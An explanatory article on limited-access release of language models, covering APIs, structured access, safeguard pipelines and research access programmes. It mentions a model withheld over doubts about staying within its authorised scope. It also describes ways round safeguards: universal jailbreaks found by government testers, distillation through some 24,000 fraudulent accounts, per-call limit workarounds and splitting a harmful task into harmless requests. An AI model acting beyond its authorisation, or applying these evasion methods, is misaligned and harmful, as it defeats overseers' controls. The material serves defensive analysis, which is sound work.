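# Limited-access release of language models: APIs, research calls and who gets access

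## What limited-access release is and how it began

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run, change and copy the model without the developer knowing. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and offer an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's program send text to the model and receive its output. Limited-access release means making a model available only through a controlled interface like this, only to people the developer has approved, or both.

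### Between private and public

Developers have tried many arrangements between keeping a model secret and publishing its weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the better-known systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
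| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a planned period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window for simple inputs and outputs | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from the user's own programs, sometimes custom training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

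Releases lower in the table let outsiders study and audit more but give the developer less control. Solaiman placed each system by how it was first released, so GPT-2 is in the second row even though anyone can now download it.

Among these levels, staged release concerns timing, while hosting and downloading concern where the model runs. Solaiman treats the choice between gated and public access as a separate one, since a developer can screen applicants for either an API or a download. Screening works much better for an API, because the developer can close an account, whereas an approved researcher who has downloaded the weights can send them to a colleague. Solaiman still considers a gated download a useful but unreliable barrier. Hosted access can reach unapproved people too, since users share passwords and screens. Plans for gradual release can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered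 its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplied the theory for the middle of this range. It defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. The arrangement must prevent the user from causing harm with the system, deliberately or not, and from getting around that restriction by modifying or reproducing the system. Shevlane compares it to laboratories that print DNA to order, which screen each order and keep the printer themselves.

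Use controls govern who may use the system, what they may use it for, and which of its abilities they can reach. Some are built into the software, such as a filter that checks a model's outputs, and others are procedural. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who does not want its model to give medical diagnoses. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model alone, vet the users and turn away anyone who wants it for diagnosis. Vetting keeps the model's medical knowledge available to other users, but it depends on applicants telling the truth or on someone monitoring what they do afterwards.

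Modification and reproduction controls exist because use controls are easy to remove from a model that people can alter. A user who has the weights can retrain the model to add an ability that the developer deliberately left out. A user who also has the training code and data can repeat the training without the part that penalised unsafe behaviour, then give the result to people the developer would have refused. The developer therefore keeps the weights and code private and protects its servers against theft. It may also cap the number of queries, because someone who collects enough outputs can use them to train a new model with much of the original's ability, a technique called distillation.

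Structured access does not strictly require an API. Shevlane describes ways to protect a model that runs on the user's own machine, such as encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or adding extra weights that leave performance unchanged until somebody tampers with them. A self-driving car may need such methods because it cannot rely on an internet connection. But he considers the local approach difficult and the cloud the natural setting for structured access, because there the developer can monitor how people use the model, change the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. A cloud interface can still reveal information about a model. Solaiman notes that outsiders used a public testing tool to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API.

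### Lending the tool without the information

The definition rests on the idea that a model is both information and a tool. Its weights are a file that people can inspect, copy and share. On the right computer, that file can also do tasks such as drafting the end of an essay or sorting social media posts by their politics. A developer can therefore share a model by giving out the file, or keep the file and give people limited use of the model.

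The AI researchers who were then debating "publication norms" mostly asked which information to release and which to withhold. Shevlane thinks that question has no good answer for technologies with both good and bad uses. Selective disclosure works for facts. For example, a government can reveal how many warheads it has without revealing other things. Knowledge of how to do something is harder to divide this way, because the same knowledge serves both harmless and harmful uses. Users either know too little to operate the technology or know enough to use it however they like.

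His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot model that Microsoft researchers trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from the forum site Reddit. They released the weights and training code but withheld the decoder, the script that generates text. The model only assigns probabilities to possible next words; the decoder picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. "Owing to occasional toxic outputs, we are unable to release the generation code", Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) wrote in a footnote to *DialoGPT*.

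Withholding the decoder gave no protection against toxic text in particular. The model could not produce any text without a decoder, and adding one enabled all of its output, including the toxic text. Decoders were also easy to find. Microsoft left the decoder to the user on the project's web page, *DialoGPT* (2019), but linked to several that other people had written, one of them ten lines long. By January 2020 it was also listing such scripts in the project's code repository. Shevlane allows that people determined enough to find a substitute might be more responsible than average, but that is a very loose filter, and Microsoft is unlikely to have relied on it, since it linked to the substitutes itself.

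DialoGPT is an extreme case, since the part that Microsoft withheld was trivial to replace. Withholding something hard to replace, such as the weights, does keep outsiders from using the model, but it prevents good uses as well as bad ones. Another footnote in the DialoGPT paper offers a small example of an alternative, an invitation-only demonstration site with toxicity controls built in. Microsoft chose who could use the model there and set the terms.

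Shevlane adds two practical points against relying on disclosure. A developer cannot take information back if its forecast of the harm proves wrong, and recipients can pass it on. OpenAI (2024), answering a US government consultation on open weights, reported that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models. Had the weights been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without going through OpenAI. OpenAI sells API access, so it had an interest in presenting this example, and cutting off an account does not prevent its owner from going to another supplier. Still, it is hard to dispute that a developer that controls access can monitor use and cut off accounts. The main objection is that this centralises power in the developer's hands, which is a concern about who holds the controls rather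 than whether they work.

### From GPT-2 to the restricted models of 2026

Limited-access release began in practice before there was a theory of it. In February 2019 OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, so it withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It published a much smaller version, a technical paper and the code for sampling text. Later that year Microsoft did the reverse with DialoGPT, releasing the weights but not the code for generating text. Because DialoGPT used GPT-2's architecture, code for generating text from such a model was already in circulation.

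OpenAI wrote that some researchers could reproduce the work, but that the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the matter. In May 2019 it turned the delay into a two-part method. Staged release meant publishing larger versions one after another, with time after each to look for harm. OpenAI released a model of 345 million parameters that month. Partnership-based sharing meant giving selected partners in AI and security early access to the two largest versions. OpenAI released four sizes over nine months, and later said it published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse.

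That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a developer cannot watch what people do with weights they have downloaded. OpenAI knew this and listed "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses" among the factors behind its May decision. Shevlane classes the GPT-2 release as selective disclosure rather than structured access, for two reasons. Model size is a crude control, since a smaller model is worse at harmless work as well as at writing fake news. Anyone could also modify a version once it was released.

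OpenAI changed course with GPT-3, the far more capable successor to GPT-2. In June 2020 it opened a private test of an API, admitting only approved customers and uses under rules described in the next section, and did not publish the weights (OpenAI, 2020). It gave three reasons for this. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights anyway. And an API let the company respond to misuse and widen access over time, whereas it could never adjust access to an open model. OpenAI listed revenue first, but outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision. Shevlane, who takes GPT-3 as his main early example, also says that the motives were partly commercial.

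Over the following years broad availability became normal. OpenAI put its flagship models into ChatGPT and other free or cheap services, keeping the weights but requiring hardly anyone to apply. In 2026 companies again limited some new models to selected users. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a set of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work. In June, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the US government had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI had agreed to the government's request, but it said that such a process should not become the long-term default and that it expected wider availability within weeks.

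By November OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra over doubts about whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. In 2020 OpenAI had screened every user because nobody could foresee what people would do with a general text generator. It screens GPT-6 Cyber customers because of one specific ability, and other customers use a different OpenAI model.

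### Exclusive, cheaper and deeper access

"Researcher access" and "early access" can refer to quite different offers. The quickest way to distinguish these offers is to ask what a rejected applicant can still do.

Sometimes nobody outside the chosen group can use the model. GPT-2's early partners had this exclusive access, and so do the vetted customers for GPT-6 Cyber. A version of a public model that refuses fewer requests also counts as exclusive access, whatever its name, because ordinary users cannot get that behaviour. The developer has to judge whether the applicant might do harm with an ability they could not otherwise get.

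Other programmes give out API credits, a prepaid allowance for a model that anyone can pay to use, including rejected applicants. Cost is still a barrier, and Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, argue that debates about openness neglect it by assuming that a released model is accessible. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta lets people download. Running it at its original precision takes at least 11 high-end graphics processors, which cost about $300,000, not including servers. A university group may find it far easier to use a closed model through an API, at a few dollars per million tokens (word fragments). Giving out credits is mostly a decision about whose research to subsidise. It adds little risk beyond that of the public API, though Solaiman and colleagues warn that malicious actors can exploit free credits.

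Deeper access lets researchers do more with a model that others can only query. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane suggested special logins for researchers and access to copies of the model saved earlier in its training. Researchers could also submit analysis code, which the developer would run on the private weights before returning the results. Rejected applicants can still query the model but cannot examine its internals. Deeper access could reveal details that help someone steal or rebuild the model, which is a greater concern here than researchers misusing its output. Shevlane left open how much a developer can reveal before that happens.

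## Controlling a model through an API

Every request to an API passes through the developer's server, so the developer can add checks at any point between the request and the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, describes in detail the checks on the GPT-5.6 series, which the company opened to the public in July 2026. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI later gave the same safeguards to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models in its next series.

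### From account to answer

Suppose a company has built a laboratory assistant on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. A scientist asks the assistant why an experiment on a respiratory virus failed. The question is probably innocent, but OpenAI lists such troubleshooting among the help it withholds from ordinary users, because the same advice could help someone develop a weapon.

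Some controls apply before the company sends any requests. It registers an account, accepts OpenAI's terms and supplies payment details, and it may also have to prove its identity or operate in a permitted country. OpenAI then issues an API key, a secret string of characters that the company's software sends with every request. OpenAI uses the key to identify which account to bill and, if necessary, shut down. Every user of the assistant shares the company's key, so OpenAI can't use it to identify the scientist. A business with many users can therefore attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stands for one user, so that OpenAI can act against that user without cutting off the others.

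By using the API, the company also agrees to OpenAI's *Usage policies*, which permit only certain uses of the model. OpenAI can suspend or close the account if the company breaks them. But software cannot check the company's purpose directly, because the server receives only text, and the same text could come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone pretending to work in one.

When a request arrives, the server first checks the rate limit, which caps how many requests or how much text an account may send in a short period, such as a minute. The server rejects anything above the cap without running the model. A quota works the same way over a longer period, such as a month. Both limits also protect the service from faulty software that sends the same request in a loop.

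The next step is a classifier. OpenAI uses a fast one that determines only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It would flag the question about the failed experiment, and probably a school pupil's question about viruses. Flagged content goes to a slower model, the "safety reasoner", which compares it with a list of threats and blocks high-risk responses. Because the fast classifier runs first, OpenAI does not have to run the slower model on conversations about unrelated topics such as cooking or tax.

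The main model may also refuse. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models not to give prohibited help, and trained them separately from the classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same requests.

If Sol starts to answer, another set of classifiers examines its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it generates text. When these resemble the patterns that come before harmful content, the server pauses the text to the user while a separate check examines the answer. OpenAI then either resumes the text or blocks it. Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, does not have these activation classifiers. All three models have the fast classifier and the safety reasoner, which scan both the question and the response.

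In this example the scientist would probably get no useful answer, unless the company belonged to OpenAI's programme for vetted biology organisations. The exchange would also become part of the account's record. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across conversations, and an account that passes a risk threshold may face closer review and eventually a ban.

### How much the checks catch

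OpenAI tested the fast classifier and the safety reasoner together on a deliberately difficult set of cases. The set included borderline conversations from real use and artificial examples of behaviour that OpenAI had not yet seen. The figures below show recall, the share of high-risk cases that the system flagged.

| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on responses | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
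| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" counts cases that either check flagged, scanning both prompt and response helps a lot in biology, but in cybersecurity it catches less than one percentage point more than scanning the response alone, and about one case in five gets past both. The miss rate in ordinary use is presumably lower because OpenAI chose hard cases, though a capable attacker will choose hard cases too.

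Recall also doesn't count false alarms, which matter to a researcher whose harmless work resembles an attack. OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it accepts that they can obstruct harmless users. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI similarly warns that the checks on its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, could stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. If the system pauses a task because the model may have exceeded its instructions, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

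The model's own refusals add protection, though how much depends on who is asking. In OpenAI's biology tests, Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe prompts. If the classifiers failed independently of the model, they would miss 5.2% of the remaining 5.7%, so about 0.3% of all such prompts would get a harmful answer.

That estimate is too optimistic for a determined attacker, who can write prompts, called jailbreaks, to defeat the refusals. OpenAI later ran a fixed set of jailbreaks against Sol with the production classifiers switched off, and the model refused only 10.3% of the severe biology attacks. OpenAI had designed the attacks to work on its earlier models, so it expected a low score. Still, the result suggests that the classifiers provide most of the protection when someone has a good jailbreak. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained with newer methods, refused 98.2% of the same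 attacks.

The full system has failed in testing as well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which work on many different requests without redesign. It found some for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. AISI had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to fix these jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI does not claim to have eliminated universal jailbreaks. It says it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding one, which is a realistic standard for judging these controls.

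### What to return and how much to allow

A developer also has to decide what the API returns. Returning only text reveals the least about the model. An API can also return some of the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens. Researchers use these probabilities to study how confident a model is, but they also help someone copy the model, because they contain more information about it than the one token it picked. A developer can compromise by returning probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Newer models also produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the developer can return all of it, a summary or nothing.

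Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Through an API, the customer uploads the examples and the developer trains a private copy on its own servers, so the customer can use the altered model without receiving its weights. Shevlane suggested that developers could offer this while vetting each proposed change on safety and ethical grounds. Vetting matters because extra training can weaken the refusals the developer built in. Tests of the original model may no longer apply to the altered one, and the classifiers may need changing too. OpenAI has to train its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ.

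A volume limit sets both a number of requests and the period over which they are counted. A research team that wants to put 10,000 test questions to a model five times each needs 50,000 requests. The job takes about 17 hours at 50 requests a minute and a week at five a minute, and either is tolerable. A quota of 10,000 requests a month would stretch the job over five months, which would rule out most projects. Both kinds of limit are mainly useful against activities that need many outputs, such as spam or copying a model, and do little about a harmful question that someone needs to ask only once.

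The developer must also decide whether the limit applies to each call, user or account. OpenAI's early guidelines for GPT-3 sometimes allowed applications that summarised text, provided that they accepted no more than a paragraph (150 tokens) and used OpenAI's content filter. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asked whether the 150 tokens applied to each user or each API call. If the cap applies to each call, an application can summarise 600 tokens by making four calls. Similarly, a person can get around a limit on each account by using several accounts.

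### Approving uses before or after launch

OpenAI at first tried to find out what every customer was building with the GPT-3 API, which it opened in 2020. An application had to pass a "production review" before its developer could release it to the public. OpenAI considered whether it supported that kind of use, how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

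Shevlane describes how OpenAI sorted the possible uses of GPT-3. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and disallowed others, such as spam. It judged the rest, including writing social media posts, case by case, based on factors such as how sensitive the subject was.

OpenAI judged applications largely by how open-ended they were. It did not want customers to build a general chatbot, which people could use for almost anything, but its documentation indicated that a chatbot limited to mathematics would probably be acceptable. A developer could build one by placing each user's question in a fixed template, after several examples in which the chatbot answered mathematical questions and declined others. GPT-3 would usually continue the pattern. OpenAI could also see the prompts the application sent, so in theory it could notice if the developer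 later made the chatbot more general than promised. Developers could also constrain an application by having a person check its output, restricting who could use it, or capping the length of inputs and outputs.

This system lasted a little over two years. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) removed the waitlist, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. It still reviewed applications before they went live. OpenAI credited the change to better safeguards, including a free content filter. It also published a list of banned content, which included adult material, even for acceptable uses, because its system could not reliably distinguish them from harmful ones.

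The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* shows that the company stopped requiring prior approval for applications on 25 October 2022. Developers still had to submit their applications, but the registration form allowed them to launch at once if they followed the policies and sent an identifier for each end user. On 9 November OpenAI dropped registration and relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations. Later that month it launched its own general chatbot, ChatGPT.

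OpenAI expected monitoring to prevent misuse more effectively and to cause developers less trouble, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. The benefit to developers is obvious. The effect on misuse is harder to judge from outside, but there is a good argument for expecting an improvement. A reviewer sees only what a developer plans to do, and can ask only about harms that somebody has already thought of. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published eight months before the notice, reported that misuse of OpenAI's API often took different forms from those the company had feared most. Monitoring can detect such unexpected misuse. But it starts only once an application has users, whereas a reviewer can insist on a safer design before anyone gets hurt.

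Scale probably mattered as well. Tens of thousands of developers were using OpenAI's platform by late 2021, and reviewing every application would have needed a large staff. A research programme with 30 participants does not have this problem and can use both methods. OpenAI still requires approval for some sensitive work. Its more recent notice, *We're updating our Usage Policies*, refers to approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses.

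### Copying a model through many accounts

Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent distillation, because a competitor can collect the API's answers and train another model on them. Developers also legitimately distil their own models to make smaller versions. Providers such as OpenAI restrict the use of their outputs to train rival models, but this rule works only if the provider can tell who is collecting the outputs and why.

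In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that operate large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

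The 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, or about 670 each. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted, but if all the exchanges had taken place in one month, the average account would have made about 22 a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer using Claude at work. A limit of 1,000 exchanges a month would not have affected that account. A limit of 100 a month would have, but the 24,000 accounts could still have collected 2.4 million exchanges every month, and the research team with 50,000 requests would have needed more than 40 years to finish.

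The companies differed widely, which the average does not show. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Moonshot made more than 3.4 million through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account even if it had 1,000 accounts. The limit of 1,000 a month could have blocked many of those exchanges. Moonshot could have spread its requests over more accounts or more months, but it would then have had to manage more accounts or wait longer. Per-account limits are therefore worth having, although they could not have stopped the campaigns by themselves.

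To catch the rest, a provider has to compare accounts and look for groups that behave like a single customer. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Prompts can also reveal a group. A prompt that requests careful data analysis is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Once a provider has identified a group, it can count the group's requests together and ban all of its accounts at once. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. By comparing accounts, Anthropic could also see MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

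The resellers also spread their requests over several cloud platforms, so Anthropic began sharing technical signs of these campaigns with other AI developers and cloud companies.

This kind of detection can flag innocent groups. Students working on the same assignment might send similar prompts from the same network at the same time, on accounts that their university pays for. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how often this happens. It does report stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often. Genuine researchers will therefore face stricter checks too.

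All of these figures come from Anthropic, and The Hacker News (2026) attributes them to the company. Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence. Anthropic also used the case to argue for controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which it already supported. The figures are reasonable evidence that a determined group can obtain millions of outputs despite a provider's restrictions. However, Anthropic only counted exchanges and did not measure how much they improved the three companies' models.

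### Splitting a harmful task into harmless requests

A user can also, without a jailbreak, divide a harmful project into parts that are each acceptable. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra covers users who combine permitted steps from different sessions, accounts and products. A classifier that examines only one conversation may not detect such a project, because that conversation may contain only acceptable requests.

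OpenAI's main answer is that severe harm takes many steps. In its account of the GPT-5.6 safeguards, OpenAI argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, specific help, so frequent refusals and bans would obstruct them even if some answers got through. It also says that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. This argument is persuasive when the user needs the model's help with plainly dangerous steps, but less so when an expert can do those steps alone and wants help only with the ordinary work around them. It also fails if one universal jailbreak works at every step, which is why OpenAI concentrates on finding such jailbreaks.

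Providers can reduce the problem by looking at more than one conversation. For Astra, OpenAI gave its monitoring systems more context about accounts it considers high-risk. It also applies stricter refusals to those accounts, rejecting most of the cyber requests with both defensive and offensive uses that it allows from other customers.

A provider can look at more context only if it can connect the requests, and sometimes it cannot. OpenAI has a separate system that monitors Astra for actions its user did not authorise. Some API requests reach that system without a lasting conversation identifier, so OpenAI can check each request but cannot join them into a sequence or pause the conversation automatically. Connecting requests is harder when a user has several accounts, and harder still when they use several companies' models, because each company has only its own logs. If the user runs part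 of the task on an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider has a record of that part.

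## Running a call for research proposals

An API's automatic checks cover only the text that users send, but a call for proposals lets a developer learn who researchers are and what they plan to do before they send any. Applicants describe a project, the developer chooses among them, and the winners usually get an allowance of API credits. Most of the large programmes give away things that other people can buy, whereas OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Program offers restricted abilities to vetted organisations. For most programmes, the hard part is therefore spending a limited budget quickly and fairly.

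### The main programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic both give researchers API credits. The OpenAI Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000, which researchers can spend on any of OpenAI's public models within 12 months. Anthropic's usual award is also $1,000, according to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), but only for work on AI safety and alignment (making a model's aims match what people want).

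Microsoft's awards have been larger. In 2023 it opened a worldwide call, *Accelerate Foundation Models Research*, for academics who wanted to use large models on its Azure cloud service. The maximum award was $20,000 in credits, according to Boston University's *Call for Proposals*, and the credits covered GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E 2 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2. A second call, for US colleges that serve minority students, offered $50,000 in unrestricted funding on top of the $20,000 in credits (Microsoft, 2024).

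The US government runs the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which gives researchers and teachers computing time, data and models from public bodies and companies. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy support it. Microsoft committed $20 million in Azure credits, according to a 2024 Washington University notice to staff. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million more through a separate track for large scientific problems, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*.

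OpenAI's newest scheme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, gives scientists accounts rather than credits. OpenAI launched it in July 2026 and has since changed the terms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* sets out the terms for the round of 23 November 2026.

| Programme | What it gives | To whom | Topics | Reviewer and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits for 12 months | Researchers at universities, research organisations and non-profits | Safety, fairness, misuse, social and economic effects, among others | OpenAI, every three months |
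| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Usually $1,000 in API credits | Safety and alignment researchers | AI safety and alignment | Anthropic, monthly |
| Microsoft, main call of 2023 | Up to $20,000 in Azure credits | Teams led by full-time faculty | Alignment, beneficial applications, scientific discovery | Microsoft, once |
| Microsoft, minority-serving institutions, 2023 | $20,000 in credits and $50,000 in funding | Eligible US colleges | As above | Microsoft, once |
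| NAIRR pilot, terms of 2024 | Computing, models and data for 12 months | US researchers and educators | AI research and education | The pilot, monthly |
| NAIRR track with Microsoft, 2025 | A share of up to $3.5 million in Azure credits | Research teams | Drug discovery, new materials, chip design | The pilot, once |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, November 2026 | Three ChatGPT Plus seats for up to 12 months | Faculty and postdoctoral researchers | Seven fields in science, engineering and mathematics | OpenAI, in rounds |

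### Choosing the topics

A narrow list of topics makes proposals easier to compare and discourages most people from applying. Anthropic follows this approach and suggests that researchers in other fields buy credits. But a linguist or a labour economist with a good question about Claude gets no help.

A broad list avoids this but needs some upkeep. OpenAI currently has two lists. Its *Researcher Access Program application* includes economic impacts, human-AI interaction and work that combines text with images or sound. The list on its grants site omits those and includes robustness and interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. Someone who finds only one list could wrongly conclude that their subject doesn't qualify, although OpenAI welcomes other suggestions on the grants site.

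Topics should also match the access on offer. Under the topic of interpretability, OpenAI invites researchers to ask how models work "mechanistically", but its credits pay only for the public API. Applicants can learn something by varying prompts and comparing the answers, but they cannot examine the model's internal calculations, which is what most interpretability researchers want to do.

A more serious worry is that a company will avoid paying for research that might embarrass it. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed six developers and interviewed outside researchers for *External researcher access to closed foundation models*. They concluded that developers control who gets access, which lets them favour work that suits their priorities or threatens their business less. The published topics don't show such a bias, since OpenAI invites studies of how people could misuse its API. But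 a company can invite research on a critical topic and still reject critical proposals, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

Public management reduces this problem but does not remove it, because companies still supply some of the resources. For example, NAIRR's 2025 track with Microsoft covered drug discovery, materials and chip design, which are all commercially valuable. A social scientist studying the harms of chatbots would have had to use another part of the pilot. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend a scheme run by an independent intermediary.

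### Deciding who can apply

Most programmes require an institutional affiliation, which is easy to check and makes fraud harder. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the programme accepts people with an active post at a university or other research organisation, and non-profits that do research. This excludes independent researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that affiliation rules can also exclude people at organisations that both campaign and do research, a common combination among those who study AI's social effects.

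Microsoft's *How to apply* set a stricter rule, requiring each team's leader to be a full-time faculty member at a degree-granting college or university. This gave Microsoft an accountable person who was likely to stay until the project ended, but doctoral students could take part only if a faculty member led the application.

Applicants to ChatGPT for Academic Researchers must be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers who have published research related to an eligible field in the past three years. The eligible fields are biological sciences, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics and physics. OpenAI can verify a publication in minutes, so the publication rule suits a programme that it hopes to expand to 100,000 people. The rule works badly for someone returning from a long absence, or for a historian who has started to study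 biology. Economists and sociologists are ineligible unless they have published in one of the seven fields, although OpenAI specifically invites studies of AI's effects on society through its Researcher Access Program.

Need is harder to put into a rule. OpenAI says it is especially interested in early-stage researchers and those with few resources, but the effect of this preference depends on how reviewers apply it. Microsoft's second call reserved the money for historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions, so applicants did not have to compete with the richest universities, but this excluded poor colleges outside those categories. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives credits to researchers in countries where it doesn't offer its API, however great their need.

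### What to put on the form

An older version of OpenAI's form, the *Researcher Access Program Application*, is a reasonable template for a small grant. Applicants gave their research question, any hypotheses, a brief design and an explanation of how the API would help. They also stated which models they wanted, how long the work would take, what it would cost and how many people needed access. They could point reviewers to earlier research. For a model with dangerous abilities, a developer would also need to know who would see the outputs and how the team would store them.

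The length of the form should depend on the size of the award. Suppose each award is worth $1,000 and one applicant in ten succeeds (an invented rate). If the form takes five hours, applicants collectively spend 50 hours per award, which works out to $20 an hour. If it takes two working days, they spend 160 hours and earn just over $6 an hour, so many would do better to work for the money. In its second call, which offered awards worth $70,000 each, Microsoft limited proposals to two pages and held a question session two weeks before the deadline.

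People can fill in a short form with little thought, or have a language model do it. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in one week. Asking for a cost estimate helps filter them. An applicant who has worked out how many tokens the experiment needs has probably thought about the experiment, and a reviewer can check the arithmetic.

The developer should also ask on the application form how many requests each applicant expects to make, and raise the rate limit when granting the credits. This would be simpler than OpenAI's process. OpenAI acknowledges that rate limits can delay people who have already received credits, but it makes them request an increase separately, and those on its free tier must first register a payment card.

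### Reviewing applications

OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December. Someone who applies on 1 April has to wait for the June review and then about four to six weeks for the credits, which might not arrive until August. A student with a summer project would have finished without them. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, so the wait for a review is much shorter. Both companies let applicants buy API access in the meantime, but that doesn't help those who applied because they couldn't afford it.

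A call with a single deadline lets reviewers compare all the proposals at once, and it can be quick. Microsoft opened its main 2023 call on 24 August, closed it on 12 September and planned to notify applicants ten days later. But 19 days is a short time to form a team and write a proposal, particularly during the summer holidays.

OpenAI's reviewers judge whether a proposal is relevant and fits the programme's priorities. They also confirm that the applicant and institution are genuine. Reviewers need time to apply even good criteria. If 2,000 applications arrive in a month and each one gets ten minutes, the review takes about 330 hours, or two people's full-time work for the month. Anthropic promises to "carefully review all entries" without disclosing how many staff do so. Harrington and Vermeulen warned that developers' selection processes might lack resources as well as transparency.

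Anthropic does not reply to unsuccessful applicants, so anyone who hears nothing after the monthly review should assume they were rejected. This saves work, but applicants can't tell whether the topic was unsuitable, the design was weak or the money ran out, and they may well send the same proposal again. OpenAI used to contact only the applicants it selected, but now emails everyone after the review. A developer with too many applications to comment on individually could at least send each rejected applicant one of a few standard reasons.

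### What $1,000 buys

API providers charge separate rates for input, the text sent to a model, and output, the text it generates. A project's estimated cost is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price.

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. A researcher using one with 500 questions might ask each question ten times, because models can answer the same question differently each time. If each answer takes 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the 5,000 answers use 5 million tokens of each. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable general model, according to Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026). At those prices, the input costs $40 and the output $200.

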